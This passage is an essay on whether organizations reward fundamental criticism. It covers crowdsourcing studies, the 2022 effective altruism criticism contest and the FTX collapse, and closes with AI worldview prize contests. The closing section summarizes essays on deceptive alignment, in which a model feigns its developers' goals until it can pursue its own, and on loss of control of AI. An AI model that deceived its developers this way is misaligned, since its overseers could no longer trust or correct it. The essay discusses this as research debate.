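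In *Distant search, narrow attention* (2015), Piezunka and Dahlander studied companies that invite suggestions from the public. They call a suggestion distant if it contains knowledge the organization doesn't already have, which is supposedly the reason for asking outsiders. They examined whether organizations give attention to distant suggestions, and whether a large pool of suggestions, which they call crowding, increases or reduces that attention. They followed how organizations handled suggestions over time, as they explained in *Companies failing to tap full potential of crowdsourcing* (Dahlander and Piezunka, 2014).

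Organizations favored suggestions close to what they already knew, especially when they received many suggestions. Companies with many suggestions simplified how they filtered them, according to *Companies failing to tap full potential of crowdsourcing*, a summary from ESMT Berlin, the business school where Dahlander worked. Writing for INSEAD Knowledge, Piezunka distinguished this effect from a lack of time, which would hurt familiar and unfamiliar ideas equally, because a large number of suggestions did additional harm to unfamiliar ones. The management scholar Henrich Greve concluded that an organization with many suggestions will use an unfamiliar idea only if it is truly exceptional.

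This evidence from real organizations covers the last two of the four stages, at which an organization rewards an objection and acts on it. It is observational, so distant suggestions may also have been less practical on average, in which case some of the filtering was sensible. A suggestion's distance also doesn't measure how deeply it challenges the organization. A proposal to use an unfamiliar material in a company's shoes could be very distant without challenging anything the company believes, while an objection to selling shoes made by badly paid workers could be entirely familiar. The result applies most directly to premise objections that come from outside the sponsor's field and rely on ideas its staff have never used.

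A sponsor can respond to crowding by inviting only people it already trusts, which reduces the number of poor reports but also changes who gets to criticize. Hunters told Akgul and colleagues that a good reputation helped them get invitations to private programs, and nine interviewees said that people without one had trouble getting program managers to take them seriously. This trade-off may be acceptable for security flaws, since past success predicts the ability to find more. But a record of finding fixable flaws is much weaker evidence that someone will notice a mistaken premise.

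### How experts score unfamiliar ideas

Giving reviewers more time might not solve the problem, because experts can mark down new ideas even when they read them carefully. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for new ideas about diseases of the hormone system and offered $2,500 to each of the 12 winners. It received 150 proposals of about six pages, each by one scientist.

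The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists as evaluators, only some of whom had published on these diseases. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, for a total of 2,130 scores. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals, writers didn't know who would judge them, and the evaluators didn't know of each other. This prevented evaluators from favoring friends or following a famous colleague's opinion.

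To measure novelty, a trained librarian described each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. Twelve keywords make 66 possible pairs. For each proposal, the researchers calculated what share of the pairs had never appeared together in an earlier paper in a large research database. They then ranked the proposals by this share.

More novel proposals got lower scores on average. A straight line fitted to the data drops by 2.67 points between the least and most novel proposals (standard error 0.64), a large effect about equal to the standard deviation of the scores (2.6). The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, and at the lower end a little more novelty raised scores, so the straight line is a little misleading. Evaluators seem to have liked somewhat new ideas but disliked those that departed furthest from earlier work.

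The estimate uses only the 689 scores for proposals from within the university, because the researchers lacked background information on the others. They controlled for the subject, the writer's publication record and features such as length and number of figures. But they could not assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals may have been worse on average. If so, the low scores were partly correct. Similarly, a judge who is right about most premises will be right to doubt most objections to them.

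Boudreau and colleagues found that the most novel proposals received lower scores than the rest, but evaluators disagreed about them no more than about other proposals. A sponsor seeking the few unusual proposals with a chance of great success therefore could not have identified them by looking for a mixture of very high and very low scores.

The researchers had firmer evidence about expertise because they assigned proposals to evaluators at random. Being closer to a proposal's subject made evaluators score it lower, with a difference of about one point between the closest and most distant evaluators. Ranking the 150 proposals by the closest experts' scores would have moved each one an average of 32 places. These experts did not seem to be protecting their own careers, since they were no harsher toward work that was both close to theirs and highly novel, where a rival would be most threatening.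 The researchers think that experts notice more problems.

The staff of a critique program's sponsor know its work most closely. They can see weaknesses in an outsider's objection that a stranger would miss, which makes them valuable but severe judges. They also have more at stake than the scientists in the experiment, who would not have lost their jobs if an unusual proposal about hormones had won. The experiment suggests that judges could be hard on radical ideas even without a selfish motive, and a sponsor's staff may also have one.

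Averaging more opinions would not remove a prejudice that most evaluators share, and hiding the writers' names did not remove it here. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching evaluators about the limits of their own judgment and giving them a statistical measure of each proposal's novelty. The measure could help an objection that uses unfamiliar evidence, but it would do little for an objection to a premise that people have repeated for decades, because the objection's keywords would already have appeared together many times.

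## The 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism

Effective altruism is the idea that people should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. Two Oxford philosophers formulated it around 2010, and donors in the movement now fund work on malaria, farm animals and threats to human survival.

In 2022, some members of the effective altruism movement held a contest for criticism of it. Unlike most bug bounties, the contest was open to objections of every kind, from a mistake in a spreadsheet to a rejection of effective altruism altogether. No single organization runs the movement, so a premise objection here is one that denies something the whole movement depends on. Two such premises are that people should try to do the most good and that they can compare different kinds of good and add them up.

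### What the organizers asked for

Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), in *Announcing a contest*, offered $100,000 in prizes of $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000. They said they might pay another $100,000 for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment" in the movement. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, helped run the contest.

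The judges were to ask how much an essay had changed their minds about something important. An essay could therefore succeed by making a judge much less confident, even if the judge still disagreed with it.

The organizers also said the judges would look for entries that were critical, important, "constructive and action-relevant", transparent, aware of existing replies, novel and focused. An entry did not need all seven qualities, and the organizers said it was fine just to point out where something was going wrong. But they preferred entries that suggested a concrete improvement, which is harder for someone who thinks the movement's central principle is a mistake.

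Other rules made it easier to submit an unwelcome essay. Critics could enter anonymously or ask for money in advance, and anyone who referred another person's winning work could earn 5 percent of the prize. At least two judges would read each entry, and no judge could veto a winner. But the organizers cautioned against criticizing a specific individual's actions or motives, especially without asking that person first. They also accepted only work published since late March 2022, which excluded most existing criticism.

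The ten judges first announced included the chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders, and three people who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism or sat on its board. Insiders can judge well whether an argument changes insiders' minds, but they also share many of the beliefs being criticized. One judge, however, described their own views as leftist and non-consequentialist, meaning they did not think that only results matter morally.

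### Who entered and who stayed away

The contest drew 341 entries. The organizers disqualified about 45, mostly because the entries were too old, and gave 31 awards worth $120,000 in total. That comes to an average of about $350 per entry, so few people can have written a long essay for the money alone.

A judge who read 170 entries reported that most of them made the same points, some of which critics had been making since 2011. Many academics attacked a version of the movement that was years out of date. Others wanted to split it in two, or proposed changes that would have made it more like ordinary charity. The judge thought the fairest recurring complaint was that effective altruists underestimate how uncertain their choice of causes is. The contest therefore drew a lot of broad criticism, though the judge thought much of it was not good.

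The judge with leftist views noted that the movement's most vocal online critics had not taken part, and asked, "Why make EA [effective altruism] better if you think it should disappear?" Even a prize gives people who want the movement to end little reason to help it improve. This judge also regretted the lack of well-informed criticism from socialists and anarchists, but became more optimistic about the contest format.

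A few people have explained why they did not enter. One reader wanted to write a fundamental critique but found the task overwhelming and doubted that the critique would be welcome. This reader cited an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had accused the contest of discouraging such critiques, so the essay itself may have helped to discourage one. *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* (Alexander, 2022) quotes another reader who briefly considered entering but shared Mowshowitz's doubts. The judge who read 170 entries said that the best criticism was never submitted because it would have been unseemly for its author to win. Nobody knows how many other objections went unsubmitted for such reasons.

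### Where the money went

The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two related entries about GiveWell, which recommends charities according to their estimated cost-effectiveness. Bates rebuilt GiveWell's calculations, found some minor errors, and criticized GiveWell for not analyzing how uncertain its results were. The judges admired the work but were not sure it should change any of GiveWell's recommendations. The criticisms aimed to improve GiveWell's analysis, and Bates seemed impressed with GiveWell overall.

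Three of the seven $5,000 prizes went to critics of particular organizations: Animal Charity Evaluators, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy. Another went to Toby Crisford, who argued against a technical idea about estimating the risk of catastrophes that nobody would survive to record. The remaining three and two $20,000 prizes went to essays that are harder to classify.

Gloor (2022), in *Population ethics without axiology*, discussed choices that affect who will exist. Gloor denied that anything is valuable in itself and held that things matter because of someone's interests or goals. Philosophers often begin instead with a theory of what is valuable in itself, such as happiness, and ask how much of it each choice would produce. In Gloor's account, everyone has to respect other people's goals, but beyond this "minimal morality" there are several defensible ways to be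 altruistic. One of them concentrates on people who already exist or certainly will exist, and gives little weight to creating additional happy people.

This contradicts a common assumption in the movement. But Gloor also concluded that, under plausible assumptions, his argument rules out only the strongest versions of longtermism, the view that people today should give high priority to the long-term future. A funder could therefore accept his whole argument and keep most of its grants. One judge, however, wrote that taking the essay seriously would strongly affect what people mean by doing good.

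In *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (2022), Tyler Alterman, who had once been highly involved in the movement, described the harm of treating everything in life as a means to doing the most good. He argued that this attitude can fail even by its own standard. For example, someone who spends time with friends only because rest improves their work may enjoy it less and rest badly. Alterman objected to how people live by the movement's principle, but told a reader that, with a qualification, he very much agreed with its broad philosophy. Whether his essay objects to a premise or to a strategy depends on whether the all-consuming attitude is essential to effective altruism.

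Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer outside the movement, attacked the principle itself. He argued that there are many kinds of good and that people cannot combine them into one quantity. He accepted that numbers can help with practical trade-offs, but thought it a mistake to treat "the most good" as a fundamental fact about the world. He also described "misery traps", such as when a man automatically converted the price of a dinner into a fraction of a life he could have saved. Members often escape by allowing themselves exceptions, such as a budget for ice cream. Nielsen objected that this is the wrong way to live, not that misery makes altruists less productive.

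Of the essays that won larger prizes, Nielsen's objects most clearly to the movement's fundamental premises, but the contest did not prompt it. He had finished a first draft before the organizers announced the contest, and he remarked that they had designed it around the movement's existing ideas. The contest rewarded his objection and probably brought it more readers.

Jennifer Lin reviewed a forecast of when AI might transform the world, which estimated the computing power such AI would need by comparing it with biological processes, including the human brain and evolution. Lin questioned whether scaling up existing methods would be enough to produce AI of this kind. She also argued that the estimate based on evolution could not serve as an upper limit unless someone could specify what kinds of program a computer should search through. Many people in the movement relied on the forecast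 to choose their priorities, so her review was an objection to strategy.

Haydn Belfield wrote about Leo Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear weapons development or policy partly because they feared losing an arms race. He worried that well-meaning people in AI would likewise become convinced that they had to beat a dangerous opponent. This is also an objection to effective altruism's strategy, but it would be an objection to the premise of an AI company that exists because its founders want to build advanced AI before someone less careful does.

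The share of the prize money that went to premise objections depends heavily on how one classifies these five. In *How democratic is effective altruism really*, Jacobs (2025) thought the winners were mostly not criticisms of effective altruism. Jacobs counted only Alterman, Nielsen and two essays that won $1,000 each, one listing critiques its writer wanted to read and the other about disillusionment with the movement.

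| Entries counted as premise objections | Prize money | Share of $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen only | $5,000 | 4% |
| The four chosen by Jacobs | $12,000 | 10% |
| Gloor, Alterman and Nielsen | $30,000 | 25% |
| The same three, plus Lin and Belfield | $55,000 | 46% |

Gloor's prize accounts for 17 percentage points, so much of the result depends on whether his essay challenged a premise or only the usual argument for it. The 46 percent figure includes two strategy objections and is better understood as the share awarded to essays that went beyond repairs, excluding criticisms of particular organizations. Gloor, Alterman and Nielsen account for 3 of the 31 awards, or about 10 percent.

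Even the lowest figure shows that the contest awarded prizes to some objections to effective altruism's premises, not only to suggested improvements. None of the figures shows whether the judges favored or penalized such objections, because the losing entries have not been classified in the same way. The organizers also did not publish a full list of the roughly 60 finalists.

### Mowshowitz's 21 assumptions

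Mowshowitz entered his essay about the contest itself and won $1,000. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought the contest mostly took as given. They included utilitarianism (the view that people should maximize total wellbeing), the emphasis on measurement, the duty to be selfless, and the value of recruiting more people. He strongly disagreed with 13 of the 21. He thought the movement wanted criticism of its tactics, and mostly also of its strategy, but only from people who worked within this framework.

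His evidence was a close reading of the announcement. He singled out the phrase "constructive and action-relevant" because people often suppress criticism by telling anyone who finds a problem to bring a solution too. He noted that many of the suggested formats, such as checking facts and evaluating organizations, were things the movement already did. He also objected to a panel of insiders. His main recommendation was to judge entries only by whether they changed the judges' minds.

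Some of this reading is strained. When the organizers wrote that they "want to reward" changes of mind, Mowshowitz inferred an unspoken "but", and he admitted that a literal reading would not support some of his interpretations. The organizers explicitly welcomed broad criticisms in the rules. Mowshowitz also said the choice of winners would be an informative experiment, and that choice is a better test than the tone of the announcement.

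The judges' published comments partly support him. They praised Bates for suggesting many concrete improvements, but thought Nielsen's essay was weaker because he offered no alternative to effective altruism. They found Alterman's and Belfield's suggestions vague, and wrote that Gloor had only a few practical suggestions and that Lin could have been more helpful to decision-makers. A preference for practical advice therefore counted against the more fundamental essays, but not enough to keep these five from winning.

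One panelist guessed that the more an essay criticized the movement's foundations, the less likely it was to make clear recommendations. Developing new foundations and working out clear actions both take a lot of work, so few writers do both. If the guess is right, rewarding practical advice puts objections to the movement's premises at a disadvantage, even when every judge would like to read them.

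The judges' method of resolving disagreements, by contrast, helped essays that challenged the movement's basic framework. The judges sometimes gave prizes to essays that only some of them valued, because such a challenge could be very important if it was right. This avoided a weakness of averaging scores, which can deny a prize to an essay that one judge loves and two dislike.

The judges gave Mowshowitz a prize for his complaint, which is some evidence that it went too far. But he said that his essay gestured toward fundamental critiques without making them. One reader complained that his strong disagreements were hard to learn from because he hadn't explained his reasons. Many judges disagreed with his list, although the one who read 170 entries found only two errors in it. Every judge had a conflict of interest because he was criticizing their contest, and at least one stood aside.

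He wanted judges to ask how far an essay had changed their minds, but an honest answer could miss most of the essay's effect. The judge who read 170 entries thought that fundamental challenges rarely change anyone's mind on first reading. An argument may shift readers' attention slightly, so that they notice the problem the next time it comes up. After about three years, they may hold different views and have forgotten the essay. The contest closed on September 1, and the organizers planned to announce the winners by the end of that month, before most of this effect could appear. The same judge thought that weak judging also contributed to the shortage of fundamental critiques among the winners, but to a lesser extent.

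### Alexander's case for specific criticism

While the contest was still open, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued nearly the opposite of Mowshowitz's view, starting with an example from his own profession. A large psychiatry conference in 2019 was full of sessions on racism, sexism and inequality in the field, and he said that most psychiatrists would gladly agree with such criticism. But they might get angry if someone asked why they prescribed esketamine rather than ordinary ketamine for severe depression. That question implies that the doctor has been failing patients and should learn to use an unfamiliar drug, whereas the broader criticism requires no one in particular to do anything.

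Alexander thought effective altruism worked the same way. He said that an essay about the movement's blind spots, such as its individualism, had a predictable conclusion and threatened nobody's status. He contrasted it with Nuño Sempere's review of $200 million in criminal justice grants by Open Philanthropy. Sempere estimated that these grants had done less good than the funder's global health grants, and questioned why the program had gone on for so long. The replies were polite, but Alexander sensed that this criticism had made people uncomfortable.

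He therefore rejected the idea that powerful people prefer specific criticism because it is less threatening. He argued that a new way of thinking usually begins with particular failures that the old one can't explain, so a hundred reviews like Sempere's might reveal a general fault in how the movement makes decisions. He thought that demanding a new framework before anyone has one mostly leads to preaching.

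In a reply that Alexander published, Mowshowitz argued that the psychiatrists were putting on a performance. He said that someone who really questioned psychiatry at the conference would get funny looks, and that people would find a way to ignore them. This is a strong objection to the example, because the complaint that psychiatry is systemically racist usually assumes that psychiatry should continue and treat people more fairly. "Antidepressants do more harm than good, so stop prescribing them" is more specific and comes much closer to denying the premise of psychiatry. Alexander showed that people can be comfortable with vague criticism, but not that they are comfortable with fundamental criticism.

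The contest's results do not suggest that the judges found specific criticism hard to reward. Bates won the largest prize for detailed work on GiveWell's spreadsheets, and Sempere and the other critics of three named organizations won a total of $15,000. The judges repeatedly complained about vague essays. But Alexander was writing about who gets upset, and judges recused themselves when someone criticized their own organization. Open Philanthropy had also already ended its criminal justice program, so Sempere's review could no longer lead to its closure.

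One of Alexander's readers compared the contest to a Catholic Church that asks people to point out its sins, but has cardinals use the teachings of Jesus to judge what counts as a sin. Alexander replied by describing a new pastor who asks his congregation for criticism, hoping to learn that he speaks too softly or that the church picnic needs more food. If someone tells him that there is no God, Alexander argued, the pastor may fairly say that he wanted a different kind of criticism, but only if he said beforehand what he wanted and has thought responsibly about God's existence at some point.

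The pastor's position is a good defense of a program with a narrow scope, but it fits this contest less well because the organizers had invited philosophical critiques and broad criticism. Alexander also said he was not accusing the movement of welcoming sweeping criticism in order to avoid specific criticism. He thought its members sincerely wanted to know if they were doing something wrong.

### "EA judo"

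Nielsen gave a different reason why effective altruists can welcome so much criticism. Suppose a critic says that paying for malaria nets is a mistake because economic growth would save more lives. An effective altruist can reply that this helps the search for the most good and ask for the evidence, and the critic has then joined the project instead of refuting it. Nielsen called this "EA judo" and estimated that at least half of the outside criticism he had heard could be answered this way.

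He considered this openness one of the movement's most attractive features, because it lets the movement keep improving its answer to what does the most good. But the openness also protects the premise, because if the movement is defined only by its aim of doing the most good, nearly every complaint becomes a suggestion for doing that better.

Nielsen answered by judging the principle by its results. Defenders of communism or free markets often say that a failed experiment was not the real thing. They may be right once or twice, but if organizations that follow a principle keep failing in similar ways, the principle is probably at fault. Several judges found "EA judo" so useful that they referred to it repeatedly after reading his essay.

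### "Shallow" and "deep" critique

A few months after the contest, an anonymous group of effective altruists published a long critique called "Doing EA Better". An extract from it, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (ConcernedEAs, 2023), argued that the movement welcomed "shallow" critiques but resisted "deep" ones. A typical shallow critique makes a technical adjustment, such as rating a charity 12 percent higher, and uses the movement's own vocabulary. A deep critique suggests that one of the movement's fundamental ways of doing things is wrong. It may also criticize prominent people, sound like the work of an outsider, or come from a different political position.

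The group's main explanation was that most work in the movement depends on a few closely connected funders, so a person who gets a reputation for heresy with one may fear losing the others. The group believed that funders were sincere when they promised to tolerate disagreement, but thought people had good reason to doubt the promise. They cited Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over a paper criticizing the study of existential risk. According to the group, senior figures had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending funders.

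One critic replied that the group had not distinguished good critiques from bad ones. The critic argued that people should not be so open-minded that they take every argument seriously, and that effective altruists may have dismissed anti-capitalist critiques because the arguments were weak. The critic also suspected that the group was asking the movement to become more left-wing without arguing for left-wing views, and asked whether it would be equally open to critics on the right. Another person said that other charities and academic fields take offense much faster. A third asked for one example of a good deep critique that had not received enough consideration.

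*Against "Effective Altruism"*, by the philosopher Alice Crary (2021), came up in this exchange as an example of a deep critique. Crary complained that the movement's supporters mostly act as though they have no serious critics, and expect skeptics to be content with attempts to "fine-tune their practice". One commenter noted that, by her own account, effective altruism would cease to exist if it accepted her criticism, and could not think of any movement that would enthusiastically fund people who called it morally corrupt. Crary had published her essay too early for it to be eligible, but the contest allowed someone else to restate her argument for the movement's members.

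The winners don't fit the group's claim well as worded. Nielsen wrote as an outsider and attacked the central principle, and Mowshowitz challenged the judges directly. The claim fits political criticism better. The judge with leftist views regretted that an essay on demographics and power in the movement won nothing, and thought it deserved at least $5,000. Its writer used GiveWell's choice of "moral weights", which determine how much different benefits count, to argue for more democratic decisions. But the same judge found too few strong critiques of this kind among the entries, so the panel was not solely responsible for their absence from the prize list.

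The group's two categories also combine traits that can occur separately. An essay may use insiders' vocabulary to reject the movement's philosophy, as Gloor's largely did. Another may attack a powerful person while accepting everything the movement stands for, as the group's main example from the contest did.

### The essay about Bankman-Fried

The essay that ConcernedEAs chose argued that the effective altruism movement was susceptible to conflicts of interest. Its author used a pseudonym, fearing damage to their career. Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a major donor who had promised to give his fortune to causes the movement favored. The author warned that relying on such donors gave the movement a reason to adopt beliefs that suited the donors. The author cited 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that had received donations from Bankman-Fried and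 covered him very favorably. The movement had not recognized or disclosed such conflicts, so the author asked readers to be skeptical of what it said about Bankman-Fried's business and related subjects.

The essay did not win a prize. In November 2022, weeks after the organizers announced the winners, FTX collapsed, and customers discovered that billions of dollars of their money were missing. In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill (2022), one of the movement's founders, wrote that he had trusted Bankman-Fried, and he condemned any misuse of customers' funds. A court sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (Schliesser, 2024) connects the sentencing with two fierce new attacks on the movement by outside philosophers.

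The essay predicted less than its reputation suggests, though it seems prophetic in hindsight. Its summary warned of a conflict of interest and of biased coverage. It did not say that FTX was taking customers' deposits or that the company would fail. The warning could have been just as sound if Bankman-Fried had been honest. Still, if the movement had followed the essay's advice, it would have looked harder at its largest donors and might have avoided promising money that it later did not have.

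The essay's failure to win a prize is weak evidence of suppression, because about 91 percent of entries won nothing, including many that judges admired. One judge later listed the essay among entries that deserved attention or had come close to an award. The judge disagreed with some of its claims but thought it had identified an important risk that might matter well beyond Bankman-Fried and cryptocurrency.

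More worryingly, the prize money came from Bankman-Fried's own fund, and the rules discouraged criticism of individuals. According to ConcernedEAs, a related comment giving reasons to be wary of him drew so many downvotes that its author eventually deleted it. Under the announcement of the winners, another reader asked how much of his wealth came from fees on scams and money laundering, and why the movement was not more curious about this. The judges may have been fair to the essay, but anyone who considered investigating the donor had reason to expect disapproval.

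This was an objection to the movement's strategy. The author accepted the goal of doing the most good but accused effective altruists of falling short of their own standards. Part of the remedy was simple, since organizations could have disclosed their conflicts of interest. But a full investigation of Bankman-Fried's fortune would have threatened the existence of the FTX Future Fund, which depended on that money.

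The case therefore supports Alexander at least as much as it supports the anonymous group. The essay was uncomfortable because it named a donor and an organization and asked people to treat them differently. Nielsen's objection was much more fundamental and won $5,000, but no particular person stood to lose money or reputation if the judges praised it.

### What the movement did with the criticism

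The entry with the clearest practical result won $1,000, one of the smallest awards. GiveWell had recommended programs that treat children for intestinal worms, partly because the treatment may raise their incomes years later. The entry argued that GiveWell's model did not properly account for how this benefit might fade over time. Alex Cohen of GiveWell agreed that allowing for more decay would make deworming look less cost-effective, and planned more research. He estimated that making the change earlier would have sent $2 million to $8 million to other programs.

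This entry proposed a correction without challenging effective altruism's basic premises. The judges cautioned that it might have overestimated the decay, so the right correction was uncertain. A $1,000 prize was still a bargain for an analysis that could redirect millions of dollars. GiveWell had also opened its own contest for people who could change its mind.

Other responses were smaller or harder to observe. The health researcher Elizabeth van Nostrand had argued that the movement encouraged veganism without warning people about its nutritional risks. Her essay convinced the judge who read 170 entries that the messaging had been wrong, and van Nostrand began arranging blood tests with a separate grant. Sempere won another $1,000 for a critique he sent only to the organization concerned. The judges encouraged him to report within a year how the organization had responded, or to publish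 the critique if the organization had not addressed his main claims. Such an arrangement puts some pressure on an organization to respond without immediately making the criticism public.

Nobody received the $100,000 that the organizers had said they might award for a major change of course, though a change of that size could take years to appear. The essays by Nielsen, Alterman and Gloor led to no public decision comparable to GiveWell's. They may have influenced individual readers in the slow way that the judge described, but such influence would be almost impossible to trace.

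Cremer was much harsher. She had proposed reforms such as protection for whistleblowers and less dependence on a few large donors. In a passage that Jacobs quotes, she wrote that effective altruists "patted themselves on the back" for holding an essay contest while leaving everything important unchanged. One of Jacobs's readers objected that the movement had discussed Cremer's ideas at length, and that critics should address the reasons people had rejected them. Another reader remembered substantial support for many of the proposals and called the discussion inconclusive. This reader thought the people with the power to act were either unconvinced or busy with something they considered more important.

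## Contests that named the belief to be attacked

In the 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism, critics had to decide which assumptions to attack. Three weeks after that contest's deadline, the FTX Future Fund, which had paid for it, published its own beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do any job a person can. The fund gave a probability for each belief and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change one.

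### A price for changing the funder's mind

Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgments that outsiders had not examined enough. They thought it quite possible that the whole concern was "a misguided sideshow", which would be an objection to the premise of the fund's AI grants. They also thought that AI might deserve even more money, or that the fund might be working on the wrong parts of the problem. The probabilities in the announcement were those of Nick Beckstead, who led the fund.

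| Belief | Stated probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, losing control of it will cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

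The thresholds were easier for skeptics to reach. An argument would have earned $1.5 million by moving a reader from 15 percent either down to 3 percent or up to 75 percent. The move down requires an argument about 5.7 times more likely to arise if the danger is unreal than if it is real, while the move up requires one 17 times more likely to arise if the danger is real.

An essay that did not shift anyone's view that far could still win $200,000 as the standard critique of one of the fund's positions. The fund also promised at least six smaller prizes.

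The fund itself would decide whether an entry had changed its views, and it could save a great deal of money by deciding that none had. Beckstead and colleagues admitted that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would acknowledge a mistake. They therefore planned a second panel, made up of "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events) chosen by the company Good Judgment. If the superforecasters thought that the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the large prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000.

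The superforecasters would see only entries that readers had upvoted or nominated, and the fund did not promise to read everything. An unknown critic therefore first had to impress readers who largely shared the fund's outlook. The fund also named two dangers from advanced AI, loss of control and the concentration of power in a few hands, but it offered prizes only for challenges to its beliefs about loss of control and about timing.

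FTX collapsed that November, so nobody found out whether the scheme would have worked. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that it was very unlikely to pay the prizes. Entries had already appeared, including Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", which is listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page.

One entrant later said the essay would almost certainly not exist without the prize or some other payment, and that writing it had not displaced other work on AI. This is one person's account, but it suggests that money can draw criticism that conviction alone would not. The same entrant noticed that another prize created an incentive to withhold information until the deadline so that an essay would look more original.

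### Open Philanthropy's version

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, did not want the entrants' work to go to waste. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) promised a new competition with the same purpose and less money. It opened in March 2023, and entrants could submit anything published since the day the Future Fund announced its prize.

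*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) required each essay to address one of two questions. The first was how likely AGI was to arrive by 2043. The second was how likely loss of control was to cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or something comparably bad) if AGI arrived by 2070. The funder would divide $225,000 among six winners.

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, and they gave two-thirds of the weight to how much an essay changed their beliefs and one-third to how well it clarified the underlying concepts. Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that entrants would not write for one person's opinions, but it published the range of their views. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 percent for the chance of AGI by 2043, and from about 5 to 50 percent for the chance of catastrophe.

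The Future Fund would have paid its largest prizes only for large changes of mind, while Open Philanthropy would pay six winners even if the best essay barely changed anyone's mind.

The legal terms were less inviting than the announcement. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* required entrants to engage critically with the relevant academic literature, and allowed the funder to disqualify anything that "disparages or injures the reputation" of the funder or its staff. This wording is probably standard, and there is no sign that anyone used it against an entry. Still, a critic who believed the funder's grants had made AI more dangerous had reason to hesitate. Neither contest question was about the grants anyway.

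Readers disagreed about the choice of judges. The philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader panel because Open Philanthropy held strong and unusual views about AI. He said a foundation offering a scientific prize would ordinarily put at most one or two of its own people on the panel. Another reader replied that the prize was meant to inform Open Philanthropy, which knew best what informed it.

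Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people with the same basic worldview as the staff, and feared judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. The funder had considered outside judges but decided they could not easily represent its point of view.

Both sides had a good case. Insiders can say whether an essay informed the funder, but they should not alone decide whether the funder's beliefs are true. The Future Fund's backup panel would have served both purposes, but Open Philanthropy did not keep it.

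### What the six winners argued

The contest drew 135 entries, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One of the two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an argument about interest rates. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, and people who expect it to kill them have almost none, so either expectation should push interest rates up. Because long-term rates, adjusted for inflation, were low, the three concluded that investors did not expect AI of either kind within 30 years, and that anyone who did expect it had to believe financial markets were badly wrong.

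Quintin Pope won the other first prize for attacking an analogy between AI and human evolution. Some researchers fear a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly grow far beyond what its developers trained it for but its good behavior does not carry over. They cite humans, whose abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards and who now often pursue goals other than reproduction. Pope replied that human abilities grew quickly because culture let people pass on knowledge that had previously mostly died with them. He argued that AI training has no similar bottleneck to remove, so human evolution is not evidence that AI abilities will suddenly leap.

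David Wheaton, who won $37,500, considered "deceptive alignment", in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals until it can safely pursue its own. To do this, a model needs long-term goals and an understanding that it is in training. Wheaton argued that it would probably learn what its developers wanted before it had either, and that by then training would have given it roughly the right goal. He put the chance of deceptive alignment by default below 1 percent.

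Zach Freitas-Groff won the same amount for using the rates of comparable past catastrophes and takeovers as a starting estimate of the risk from AI. Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that AI that learns only by imitating people would probably not threaten humanity's existence, and answering arguments that it would.

Alex Bates, who also won $25,000, took a model that estimates the risk from AI by multiplying several probabilities together, and replaced its single figures with ranges. This produced many possible worlds with a low risk and a few with a very high one. For example, if nine worlds in ten had a 1 percent risk and the tenth had a 51 percent risk, the average would be 6 percent, although the typical world would be much safer. The average would still be the right number for calculating expected deaths, so a funder could accept the argument and keep its budget. Bates's essay is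 a strategy objection because it would give the funder more reason to find out which kind of world it was in.

Open Philanthropy's AI grants rest on at least two premises: that powerful AI may arrive within decades, and that people could lose control of it with disastrous results. The essay on interest rates contradicts the first premise for anyone who trusts markets on the subject. Wheaton's essay comes close to contradicting the second, because deception is one of the main ways people might lose control without noticing. The two essays won $87,500, 39 percent of the prize money.

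Pope removed one argument for the second premise but left others in place. Freitas-Groff offered a starting point that further evidence could change, and Cohen's conclusion covered only one way of building AI. For Open Philanthropy as a whole, even the first two essays were objections to strategy, because it also spends heavily on global health and could continue without its AI program.

All six winners argued for less worry than the funder's published work expressed, or for a less worrying way of calculating the risk. Prendergast's theory of yes men would predict agreement with the funder instead, but the funder had told its judges to reward changes of mind. According to the announcement, the judges liked some essays for arguing clearly for a conclusion the judges rejected.

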